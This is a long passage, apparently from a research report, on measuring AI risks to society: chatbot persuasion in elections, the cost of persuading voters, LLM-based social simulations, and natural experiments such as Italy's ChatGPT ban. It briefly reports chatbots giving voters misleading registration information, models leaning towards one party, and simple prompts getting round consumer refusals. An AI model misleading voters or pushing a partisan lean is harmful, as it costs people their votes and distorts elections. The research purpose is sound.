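Effects in real campaigns are usually far smaller. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. Its best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and its most optimistic estimate is one in 175. At one in 800, a campaign that reached 500,000 voters would gain 625 votes.

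They explain this by what voters already know. By the last weeks, people have heard most of the arguments from the media, and many of them use the party label to decide how to vote. Campaign contact changed votes on ballot measures, which have no party label, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Contact long before a general election can also work, but the effect fades. In August 2016, canvassing in Ohio increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but the increase had disappeared by election day. The same canvassing programme had no detectable effect on that race in the final weeks.

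The chatbot results partly fit this pattern, since the effect was larger for the Massachusetts ballot measure than for the presidential race. The American experiment also took place two months before the election, when Kalla and Broockman would expect some short-lived persuasion. The large effects in Canada and Poland are harder to explain, because those elections had party labels too. Perhaps voters there are less attached to their parties.

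Political adverts have similarly small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advert changed voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect varied little with the advert, the viewer or the timing. But this is the effect of one extra advert on people who had already seen many. The experiments didn't measure the effect of a whole campaign, which could be large if each further advert added as much as the first. In a field experiment with online adverts viewed more than 1.1 million times, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on precincts' actual vote shares.

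Canvassers, like chatbots, can answer a voter's own objections. Yet when Kalla and Broockman combined their own studies with earlier ones, personal contact near a general election had an average effect of only 0.58 points, with a range that included zero. These results might still not apply to chatbots. AI beat professional canvassers in paid text conversations, but those conversations weren't about candidates in the last weeks of a campaign. The most useful new evidence would be a field experiment that tests a chatbot under those conditions.

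### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of finding and persuading people. In its two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots based on Claude were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case, including real campaign adverts. Waldron reports that Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot was about four times as effective as earlier presidential adverts. Chen and colleagues' comparison is more direct because they tested chatbots and adverts on the same policies in the same experiment, but it provides less evidence about persuading people to support a candidate.

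One of the policies was to let immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after a conversation or a video, and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The researchers based their cost estimates on the 5-point increase. They then placed adverts on Meta inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and recorded how many did.

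| Method | Cost per contact | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper than adverts largely because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and didn't reduce the chatbots' effect at all. With the median answer, persuading a voter through YouTube would cost about $7. If the chatbots' effect also fell to 14% of its survey value, persuading a voter with the cheapest chatbot method would cost about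 $340. "Persuading" here means changing someone's mind about a policy, and changing their vote for president is presumably harder.

Reaching enough voters is a further obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) had a conversation of at least two messages from them. If every voter in the illustrative country saw that advert, there would be about 88,000 such conversations. With a 3-point effect and 40% persistence, these would produce about 1,060 votes. A campaign that recruited people this way would find it very hard to reach even 5% of voters.

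People who did respond might also be harder to persuade than participants in an experiment, who stay in the conversation because they are paid. People outside an experiment can close the chat, or hear the other side's reply an hour later. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. A party's chatbot may also attract mostly its own supporters, who can't become much more supportive.

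Experiments could understate the effect because their participants may expect persuasion. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Someone who asks an everyday assistant about a candidate doesn't expect this, and someone who asks it how to vote presumably wants to follow the answer.

### Do the effects cancel out?

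One view is that elections are fairly safe because persuasion fades and rival campaigns copy each other's methods. If both main parties run equally good chatbots, neither gains much. However, rival campaigns cancelling each other out doesn't explain why ordinary campaigning has so little effect. Kalla and Broockman point out that most field experiments choose at random which individual voters to contact, so an opponent can't reply only to those voters. The average effect was close to zero even without such replies.

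Equal effort by both parties might not cancel out exactly either. Suppose each party's chatbot talks to 250,000 of the other side's supporters, and the American results translate directly into votes. If 40% of the effect persists, a chatbot as effective as the pro-Harris one gains 3,900 votes and one as effective as the pro-Trump one gains 1,510, which leaves the first party 2,390 votes ahead.

The opposing view is that small effects add up when one company's model shows the same political lean to everyone. The lean affects people who never chose to hear from a campaign, and a rival party can't reply in the conversation. It also matters less that the effects fade, because people can keep asking the model questions until polling day.

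Both views are compatible with the same effect per person, but they differ on whether the influences on different voters are independent or share a direction. Suppose a million conversations each change a voter's chance of voting for a party by 0.2 percentage points. The expected gain is 2,000 votes if they all favour the same party, but zero if half favour each side.

When people use models from several AI companies, the combined effect on an election depends on which way each model leans and how many persuadable people use it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test of two models on nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. The researchers queried the models through their developer interfaces and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. These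 opposite leans would cancel only if the two models changed equal numbers of votes. If 60% of voters used one assistant and 20% used the other, for example, two-thirds of the more widely used assistant's effect would remain.

Forcing a model to choose also exaggerates what most users see. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok initially declined to answer the same question, although the lead researcher, Tapan Parikh, said that simple prompts could get around the refusals.

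### What chatbots told American voters in 2026

The share of voters that an assistant with a political lean reaches depends on how many people ask it about politics. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of these, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. But AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites another survey in which two in five Americans had used AI tools to search for election information. "AI tools" may include the summaries that search engines now put above their results, which many people read without choosing to use a chatbot.

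Whether a chatbot recommends a candidate depends heavily on how users ask. Researchers at Yale studied about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, and let them talk to four systems in their own way. Once users had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations favoured a party.

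A Princeton team found far fewer recommendations when it sent fixed questions through people's own ChatGPT accounts in five states with close Senate races. Before the vote, ChatGPT named a better match for a voter's stated priority in only 2 of 576 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). The format may explain part of the gap, since the Princeton questions mentioned a single priority while Yale's participants could explain themselves over several messages. An audit that uses only fixed questions could therefore miss much of the advice people receive.

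The Princeton team also found that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. When the team repeated the audit after the election with 167 users, the lean was 0.08 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. Such a lean would mostly cancel out in the national vote, though it might make people on both sides more certain of their views.

Another result shows how quickly one company can change the answers its users get. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to questions seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. About a week after the election, none did, and ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most of them favouring Democrats. The change came too late to affect the vote, but it is some evidence that effects can add up, because a change to one product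 can reach all its users at once. A company can also use such a change to correct a political lean.

In the earlier example of a European election, the biased assistant moved 10,000 votes because half of the ten million voters used it and 0.2% of those users switched their vote. It would move 1,600 votes if only 8% of voters asked it about the election, and 8,000 if 40% did. The 0.2% is still a guess. The experiments on candidates can't provide a better estimate because they used chatbots instructed to argue for one side.

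The public evidence from the elections of 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of experiments on attitudes and intentions, surveys of chatbot use, and audits of chatbots' answers. None of these measures how many votes chatbots changed. Ordinary opinion polls can't measure this either, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and 8,000 votes would be less than a tenth of a point.

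A chatbot can also make people lose their votes without persuading them of anything. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven AI products in October, in which 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong registration deadline. Anthropic, whose model made many of the errors, objected that some of its safeguards may not have been active in the test, but the testers said they got comparable results through its website. By Pew's figures, about 3.2% of adults use chatbots for this kind of information. In a country of 10 million voters, that would be 320,000 people, and if each asked one question, about 19,000 of them would get a potentially harmful answer. Many would notice the mistake or vote anyway. The rest would lose their votes, even if they were spread evenly between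 the parties and the result of the election hardly changed.

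## Simulated populations and the spread of influence

The formula for votes gained counts only the people a campaign reaches, but people also react to each other. Someone may share a rumour, join a protest or take their savings out of a bank only after seeing enough others do it, so a small effect on a few people can spread widely or stop with them. Researchers study this by simulating a population, and since 2023 many have used language models to generate each person's behaviour.

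### One missing person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting.

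The average threshold is 49.50 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other, which is a problem for any assessment based on averages. Suppose one chatbot lowers the thresholds of the 50 most cautious people in the second crowd by ten each. The average falls by 5, but there is still only one rioter. If another chatbot instead lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, the average falls by only 0.01, but all 100 people riot. An experiment that reported only the average effect would make the first chatbot look 500 times as dangerous as the second.

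Granovetter's general formula is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. To use the formula, an assessor needs the whole distribution of thresholds, and even that is not enough if people can see only their neighbours.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than Granovetter's. In his model, people always act once their threshold is reached and never before. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) instead give each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as others join. At one of their settings, someone with threshold 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining at each step, so a single gap in the thresholds rarely stops the riot. They found that a little randomness made outcomes much more predictable. It could also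 start a riot in a group that had too few instigators, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. A country is therefore unlikely to be one person away from a riot, but an assessor still can't predict the outcome from the average threshold.

### From simple rules to language models

The threshold crowd is a simple agent-based model. To build one, a researcher creates **agents** with traits such as a threshold; a **network** that determines who sees whom; and an **update rule** for what each agent does next. Finally, the researcher does **calibration**, adjusting the numbers until the model reproduces real data.

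A model of rumours in a town might have 10,000 agents who each follow 50 others and share a rumour once two of those 50 have shared it. The researcher adjusts these numbers until simulated rumours spread about as far as real ones did in the past, then adds 100 fake accounts and sees what changes. Because chance affects who hears what, the researcher has to run the model many times.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) report in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that critics have long complained that modellers based the rules of agent-based models on intuition, that a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, and that other researchers could almost never reproduce the results. Even a model that fits well shows only that its rules could have produced the pattern, since different rules might produce the same one.

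When a language model plays each agent, it replaces the update rule. The software gives the model the agent's profile, some memories and the posts the agent can see, and the model chooses an action and writes any text. This lets agents respond to the content of a persuasive message, whereas a threshold rule ignores how good the argument is. However, nobody can write down the rule that the agents now follow.

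An early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), put 25 such agents in a small simulated town. After two simulated days, the researchers measured how news had spread by asking every agent whether it knew about a Valentine's Day party and who was running for mayor.

Later systems are far larger. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator of X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. The agents can post, follow, like and take 18 other actions, and a recommendation system selects which posts they see. In the largest run, the same account posted true and false versions of four news stories. For every story, more of the agents' later posts resembled the false version than the true one.

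This is weak evidence about misinformation, because there were only four stories and the researchers measured resemblance by shared words. There was also less activity than the number of agents suggests. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each of 60 steps, so more than half would never have done anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such choices as a trade-off between the number of agents, computing power, running time and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour.

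*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates more than 10,000 agents who work, shop, travel around a city and message each other. Each has about 492 interactions a day, but about 466 are requests for information about the city and only nine are messages to other agents. In one experiment, agents discussed gun control. With no intervention, 39% became more extreme and 33% more moderate. When agents received only messages they already agreed with, 52% became more extreme. When they received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% changed sides.

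Those last two figures add up to 100%, so every agent changed its view. Real people's views are much harder to change. Campaign contact barely changed votes in the general elections that Kalla and Broockman studied. Gun control is a different subject, but it seems very unlikely that opposing messages would change everyone's view of it.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) comes closest to simulating AI-made influence, by adding coordinated malicious agents to OASIS. These agents share a communication channel and a group memory, and comment on each other's results, much like the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. Ordinary OASIS has no such coordination, so a researcher can run the same population with and without it and compare how far false content spreads, which would be impossible on a real platform.

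### Do the agents behave like the people they represent?

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of individual agents. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a language model predicted their answers. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matched the person's. The project began in 2024, but the accuracy figures come from a later version that used Claude Opus 5.5.

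| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

People's own consistency is a sensible benchmark, because a model can hardly predict answers that people themselves change, but it can make results sound better than they are. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier result in which interview-based agents reached 85% of participants' own consistency. Because participants changed some of their own answers, the agents got fewer than 85% of answers right. On the figures in the table, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure.

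Demographic details, which many simulations rely on, barely improved predictions over guessing the most common answer. Interviews helped a good deal in predicting opinions but not behaviour. In five economic games played for real money, no version of the prompted model predicted people's choices better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. This matters for simulating an election or a bank run, which requires predicting what people do.

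Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On survey questions it had not seen, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would need to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.6% for a baseline that assumed every group answered like the country as a whole, so the simulation was only slightly better.

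None of these tests involved agents influencing each other. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing OASIS with 198 real cascades of posts on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. The typical error was about 30%. The simulated posts reached about the right number of people, but through shorter chains of sharing. This is a reasonable start for a simulator, but an error that large could easily hide the difference between two successive AI models.

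Most simulations have had weaker checks. Of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Stricter checks often measured the wrong thing. For example, a simulation meant to test a platform's ranking system might be compared with real posts for writing style, even though the test depends on how and when users react to each other. Larooij and Törnberg call the right standard operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose.

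They also found that none of the studies had done the necessary sensitivity analysis, which means changing the settings to see whether the result holds, and that most relied on a single run. Computing time is part of the reason. The million-agent run of OASIS took up to a week on 24 powerful graphics processors. Testing every combination of three values for five settings would take 243 runs, or more than four years at that speed. Smaller populations would make this feasible, and running a small simulation 243 times is probably more useful than running a huge one once.

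Three papers published in 2026 continue the criticism: the journal version of the review, titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*; *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*; and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*.

### Too alike, too agreeable and too well read

Simulated populations have too little variety. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic details, its answers varied 70% as much as people's did, measured by standard deviation. With interviews and surveys, the figure was 87%. This shortfall matters in a threshold model because the unusual people start the cascade.

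In a crowd like Granovetter's second example, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 15, his formula predicts that nearly everyone ends up rioting. If a simulation keeps the same average but shrinks the standard deviation to 70% of its true value, or 10.5, about 1% riot. At 87%, the riot still spreads to nearly everyone, but if the true standard deviation were 13.5, the same reduction would stop the riot at about 3%. Nobody has shown that simulations reduce the variation in thresholds as much as they reduce it in survey answers, but a simulation with this flaw could miss a cascade entirely.

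A simulation of a particular person, often called a digital twin, can drift towards the model's own view. Peng and colleagues found that such simulations can fail to capture what is individual about someone, and Park and colleagues repeated some of their tests. With only demographic details, the simulated person agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation that had no information about anyone 75% of the time. With the interviews and surveys, it agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the no-information simulation 64% of the time.

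Those tests collected one answer at a time. In a long simulation, even a weak pull towards the model's default opinion could build up. If each exchange moved an agent 5% of the remaining distance towards that opinion, the agent would move 64% of the way after 20 exchanges. The researcher might then report that the population had reached a consensus, when it had only converged on the default opinion of the model that played every agent. This could be what happened in the gun-control experiment, although agents that are too polite to disagree would produce the same result. Repeating the experiment with a different language model would help show whether the consensus depends on the model.

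Many of the events that researchers use to test language models appear in the models' training data. Piao and colleagues report that their agents travelled less during a simulated Hurricane Dorian, which struck in 2019, and that a basic income made agents spend more and feel less depressed, as in a real trial in Texas. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may reproduce its training data instead of predicting what people would do. The hurricane is also an easy test, since almost any model would predict that people stay at home. A better test would use an experiment with unpublished results and record the prediction in advance.

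### Ranking without measuring

Defenders of simulation can reply that people often need only a ranking of the options to make a decision. A platform that wants to limit inflammatory posts has to know which measure works better, but not exactly how many posts each would stop. In Piao and colleagues' simulation, suspending accounts that repeatedly shared such posts limited the spread of the posts better than cutting the links that carried them. The platform could try suspensions first and check the result on real users.

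Park and colleagues provide some support for this defence. They repeated five published experiments with simulated people, and even when the simulation drew on interviews and surveys, it exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. In the formula for votes gained, that would turn 6,000 votes into 29,400. Yet the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, so effects that were larger in reality tended to be larger in the simulation. With only five experiments, however, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of the studies.

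A ranking can also be wrong if the simulation exaggerates some effects more than others. OASIS found, for example, that agents and people responded similarly when a comment started with one like. When it started with one dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes, while people were more likely to correct the score upwards. A simulation with this bias would overrate an influence campaign that voted down its opponents' comments compared with one that promoted its own.

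The case for using simulations to find tipping points is stronger, but it mostly favours simple ones. The threshold model shows that a missing instigator can matter more than the average level of support, even though it doesn't predict anyone's behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg value such models because a reader can see why the result occurs. They doubt that language-model agents can serve the same purpose, since nobody fully understands why each agent acts as it does. Researchers could use a simple model to identify which quantity matters, then measure it in an experiment on real people.

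### Before a simulation could hold back a model

A developer could have its new model and the one it already sells write propaganda for the same simulated population, then compare how far each model's propaganda spreads. The result would justify delaying a release only if the simulated people respond to messages as real people do. The developer could check this against new experiments on volunteers, including how quickly the effect fades. The check should also include campaigns that failed, because a simulation in which every campaign succeeds would make any model look dangerous.

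The simulation would have to reproduce who shares what with whom, and how much people differ, on data that neither the researchers nor the language model had seen. The difference between the two models would have to hold across repeated runs, reworded instructions and different language models simulating the population. Changing the language model is particularly important if the developer's own model simulates the people, since they might be unusually easy to persuade with arguments from that same model. The simulation should also predict better than a simple threshold model, or there is little reason to use it.

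OASIS comes closest to passing these tests on the spread of posts, and the interview-based agents come closest on individual opinions, but neither has passed them all. A worrying result from either could still justify an experiment with real volunteers, which would cost much less than delaying a release. A reassuring result should count for less, because a simulated population with too little variety can make a dangerous model look safe.

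## Detecting effects after deployment with natural experiments

Once a model is in use, researchers can study real people instead of simulated ones, but they may struggle to find a comparison group. If loneliness rises in a country where nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can't observe the same country without AI. The few people who still avoid it probably differ from everyone else in age, work and outlook.

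Researchers look for a natural experiment, which is an event outside their control that leaves some people exposed to AI and others not, such as a ban or an outage. They can also create this difference in exposure themselves, for example by paying randomly chosen people to stop using AI for a while.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose an AI companion app launches in one country but not in its neighbour, and surveys in both measure the share of adults who often feel lonely.

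| | Before the launch | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the app | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Neighbour without it | 18% | 22% | +4 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the app for all 6 points. But loneliness also rose by 4 points in the neighbour, so a better estimate is

(26 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 2 points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the app, loneliness would have risen by the same amount in both countries, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't test this directly, but the assumption is more plausible if the two countries moved together in earlier years. Even then, a recession that hit only one of them in the launch year would distort the estimate. The estimate would also be wrong if people in the neighbouring country used the app. If it raised loneliness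 there by 1 point, the true effect would be 3 points rather than the estimated 2.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions in public on the website Stack Overflow. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. The site had already been shrinking for years, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, since OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Relative to these sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months, and by about 25% by the end of that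 period.

The evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall is fairly strong. Stack Overflow and the other four sites had followed similar trends before the release, and the fall tended to be larger for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the other four sites too. The true effect is at least 25% only if nothing else hurt Stack Overflow, or helped the other sites, at the same time.

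It is less clear whether the fall is a harm. A programmer who gets a correct answer from ChatGPT is better off, but nobody else can read that answer, and future models can't learn from it unless the company that holds the conversation uses it.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the site for three years after the release. The share of questions that were basic fell from about 33% to 6.7%, while the share that were advanced rose from 15% to 53.8%. This is compatible with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' earlier finding of similar falls among novices and experts, because experts ask basic questions too.

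The longer study's main weakness is that it compares Stack Overflow only with its own past, so other changes over those three years could explain part of the shift. The mathematics forums would no longer be much use as a comparison, because later models are good at mathematics.

### A launch that reached Australia late

A company can accidentally create a comparison group when it launches a feature in some countries before others. In October 2023, the petition site Change.org fully released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada, eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects. This method assumes that the launch order was unrelated to how petitions in each country would have changed without the tool. Trends in the four countries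 were parallel before the launch, which supports that assumption.

Access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, previously 110 words long, and made petitions 23% more similar to each other. Independent raters judged petitions produced with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. Yet the share that got a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% range −6.4 to +1.3), so the tool may have had no effect on that share or may even have lowered it.

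This may be because petitions compete for the same readers, as job applicants compete for the same interviews. If so, a test that showed volunteers one petition at a time would overstate the tool's usefulness. But the range is also consistent with a small improvement. Corpus and colleagues knew who had access to the tool but not who used it, although they estimate that it wrote over half of the petitions in the countries that had it.

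### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country from 31 March to 28 April, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). A ban like this is useful to researchers if its timing is unrelated to the outcome they are studying and people actually stop using the tool.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released three weeks into Italy's ban on ChatGPT, compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, and then recovered.

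A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and used broader measures of output. It found no clear overall effect. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two working days after the ban, perhaps because they no longer wasted time on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

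The choice of measure probably explains much of the change. Only about 2.4% of the users in the first paper's main sample released software on a given day, and none of its broader measures of output changed significantly. A government that relied on the first paper would have thought that losing ChatGPT seriously hurt programmers.

Even the later result is weak evidence about the effects of losing access to AI, because GitHub's own coding assistant and the chatbots Claude and Bard still worked in Italy, and searches for ways around the ban jumped. Easter also limited the comparison to four working days. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of GitHub users, compares Italy with France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. Including the period after the ban provides a useful check, because an effect caused by ChatGPT should reverse when ChatGPT returns.

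The ban also affected the quality of information about companies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian company. Comparing analysts of the same company is a good way to rule out company news as the cause. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, which often means traders are less sure what a share is worth. In this case, AI seems to have been improving the information people had.

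Outages allow similar comparisons. Most last only hours, so they might reveal an effect on that day's homework but not on trust in newspapers. Their timing isn't random either if heavy use causes them.

### When the model changes overnight

A developer can change an assistant's behavior for hundreds of millions of people in a day. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it for mental health support, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Outsiders could have noticed this change from public posts long before OpenAI publicly committed to doing anything about mental health.

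In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. Users objected so strongly that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "I cried all morning."

Attributing such reactions to the model means assuming that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, which is hard to check when everyone gets the new model at once. People who post about an assistant are also unlikely to be typical users, and grief at losing a model shows attachment, which isn't always harmful. OpenAI could run a better study by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4o for hours a day with people who had barely used it, and surveying both groups before and after the switch.

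### Offering AI at random, or taking it away

With random assignment, researchers don't need to assume parallel trends. An employer may not be able to make staff use an AI assistant, but it can offer the assistant to some of them at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes such an experiment with customer-service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Using the assistant shortened chats by 4.2%, but offering it had only about a quarter of that effect because many staff who had the assistant didn't use it.

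Researchers calculate the effect of use by dividing the effect of the offer by the increase in use. If an offer leads an extra 25% of staff to use the assistant and shortens the average chat by 1%, the extra users' chats must have become 4% shorter. This assumes that the offer affects chats only by getting more staff to use the assistant, which would be false if staff worked faster because the offer made them think managers were watching. The estimate also applies only to people who use AI because of the offer, who may differ from those who would have used it anyway.

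Researchers have also used random assignment to study learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some students could use AI while learning and others could not, and all of them took a test without it about a week later. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare courses where AI can easily do the students' work with courses where it can't. This comparison covers real courses over several years, but grades can rise because AI did the work. The experiment avoids that problem because students took the test without AI.

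For established users, the natural experiment to run is withdrawal. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that the month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT had no group that gave it up. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They paid about half to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to do so for one day. The one-day break made the two groups' experiences more alike, which helps stop people from dropping out or giving the answers they think the researchers want.

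Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and two weeks after the experiment the difference was 0.16. People in that group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. There was no detectable effect on their mood or broader well-being.

This is better evidence of causation than a survey of heavy users, but it is not conclusive. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If lonelier people were more likely to leave one group than the other, the estimate would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Repeated surveys made it more precise than planned, but estimates that only just reach statistical significance are often too large. Giving up AI for two weeks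 while friends and colleagues keep using it is also different from living in a world where AI never existed.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness. This seems to conflict with the result from Zhao and colleagues, but the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs. With two equal groups and a simple comparison, a trial of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

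### Paying people to leave Facebook

An experiment that Meta ran with academics before the 2020 US election is the best model for what AI companies could permit. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote, and the others $25 to stay off for one week. Meta recruited participants through its apps and supplied data on their use. The team matched participants to state voting records.

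Leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of the news and their political activity online. The estimated effects on turnout, polarisation and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. For turnout, the data are still compatible with an effect of up to about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. For dislike between supporters of the two parties, they are compatible with no change or a fall of up to 0.062 standard deviations. This dislike has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so five extra weeks off Facebook might have undone as much as almost three years of growth.

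Among participants, leaving Facebook reduced Trump's margin over Biden by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 4.6. This result just missed the stricter significance threshold that the team had set in advance because it was testing many outcomes. Biden won Georgia, a decisive state, by about 0.2 points, so an effect too uncertain to count as a finding could still have been many times larger than his margin there.

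### How many people would a trial need?

The earlier figure of 1.4 million people per group came from a standard formula, which also works for votes. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in a party's support at the 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the share who would vote for the party anyway and d is the change. If p is 50%, the numbers are as follows.

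| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,570 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,200 |
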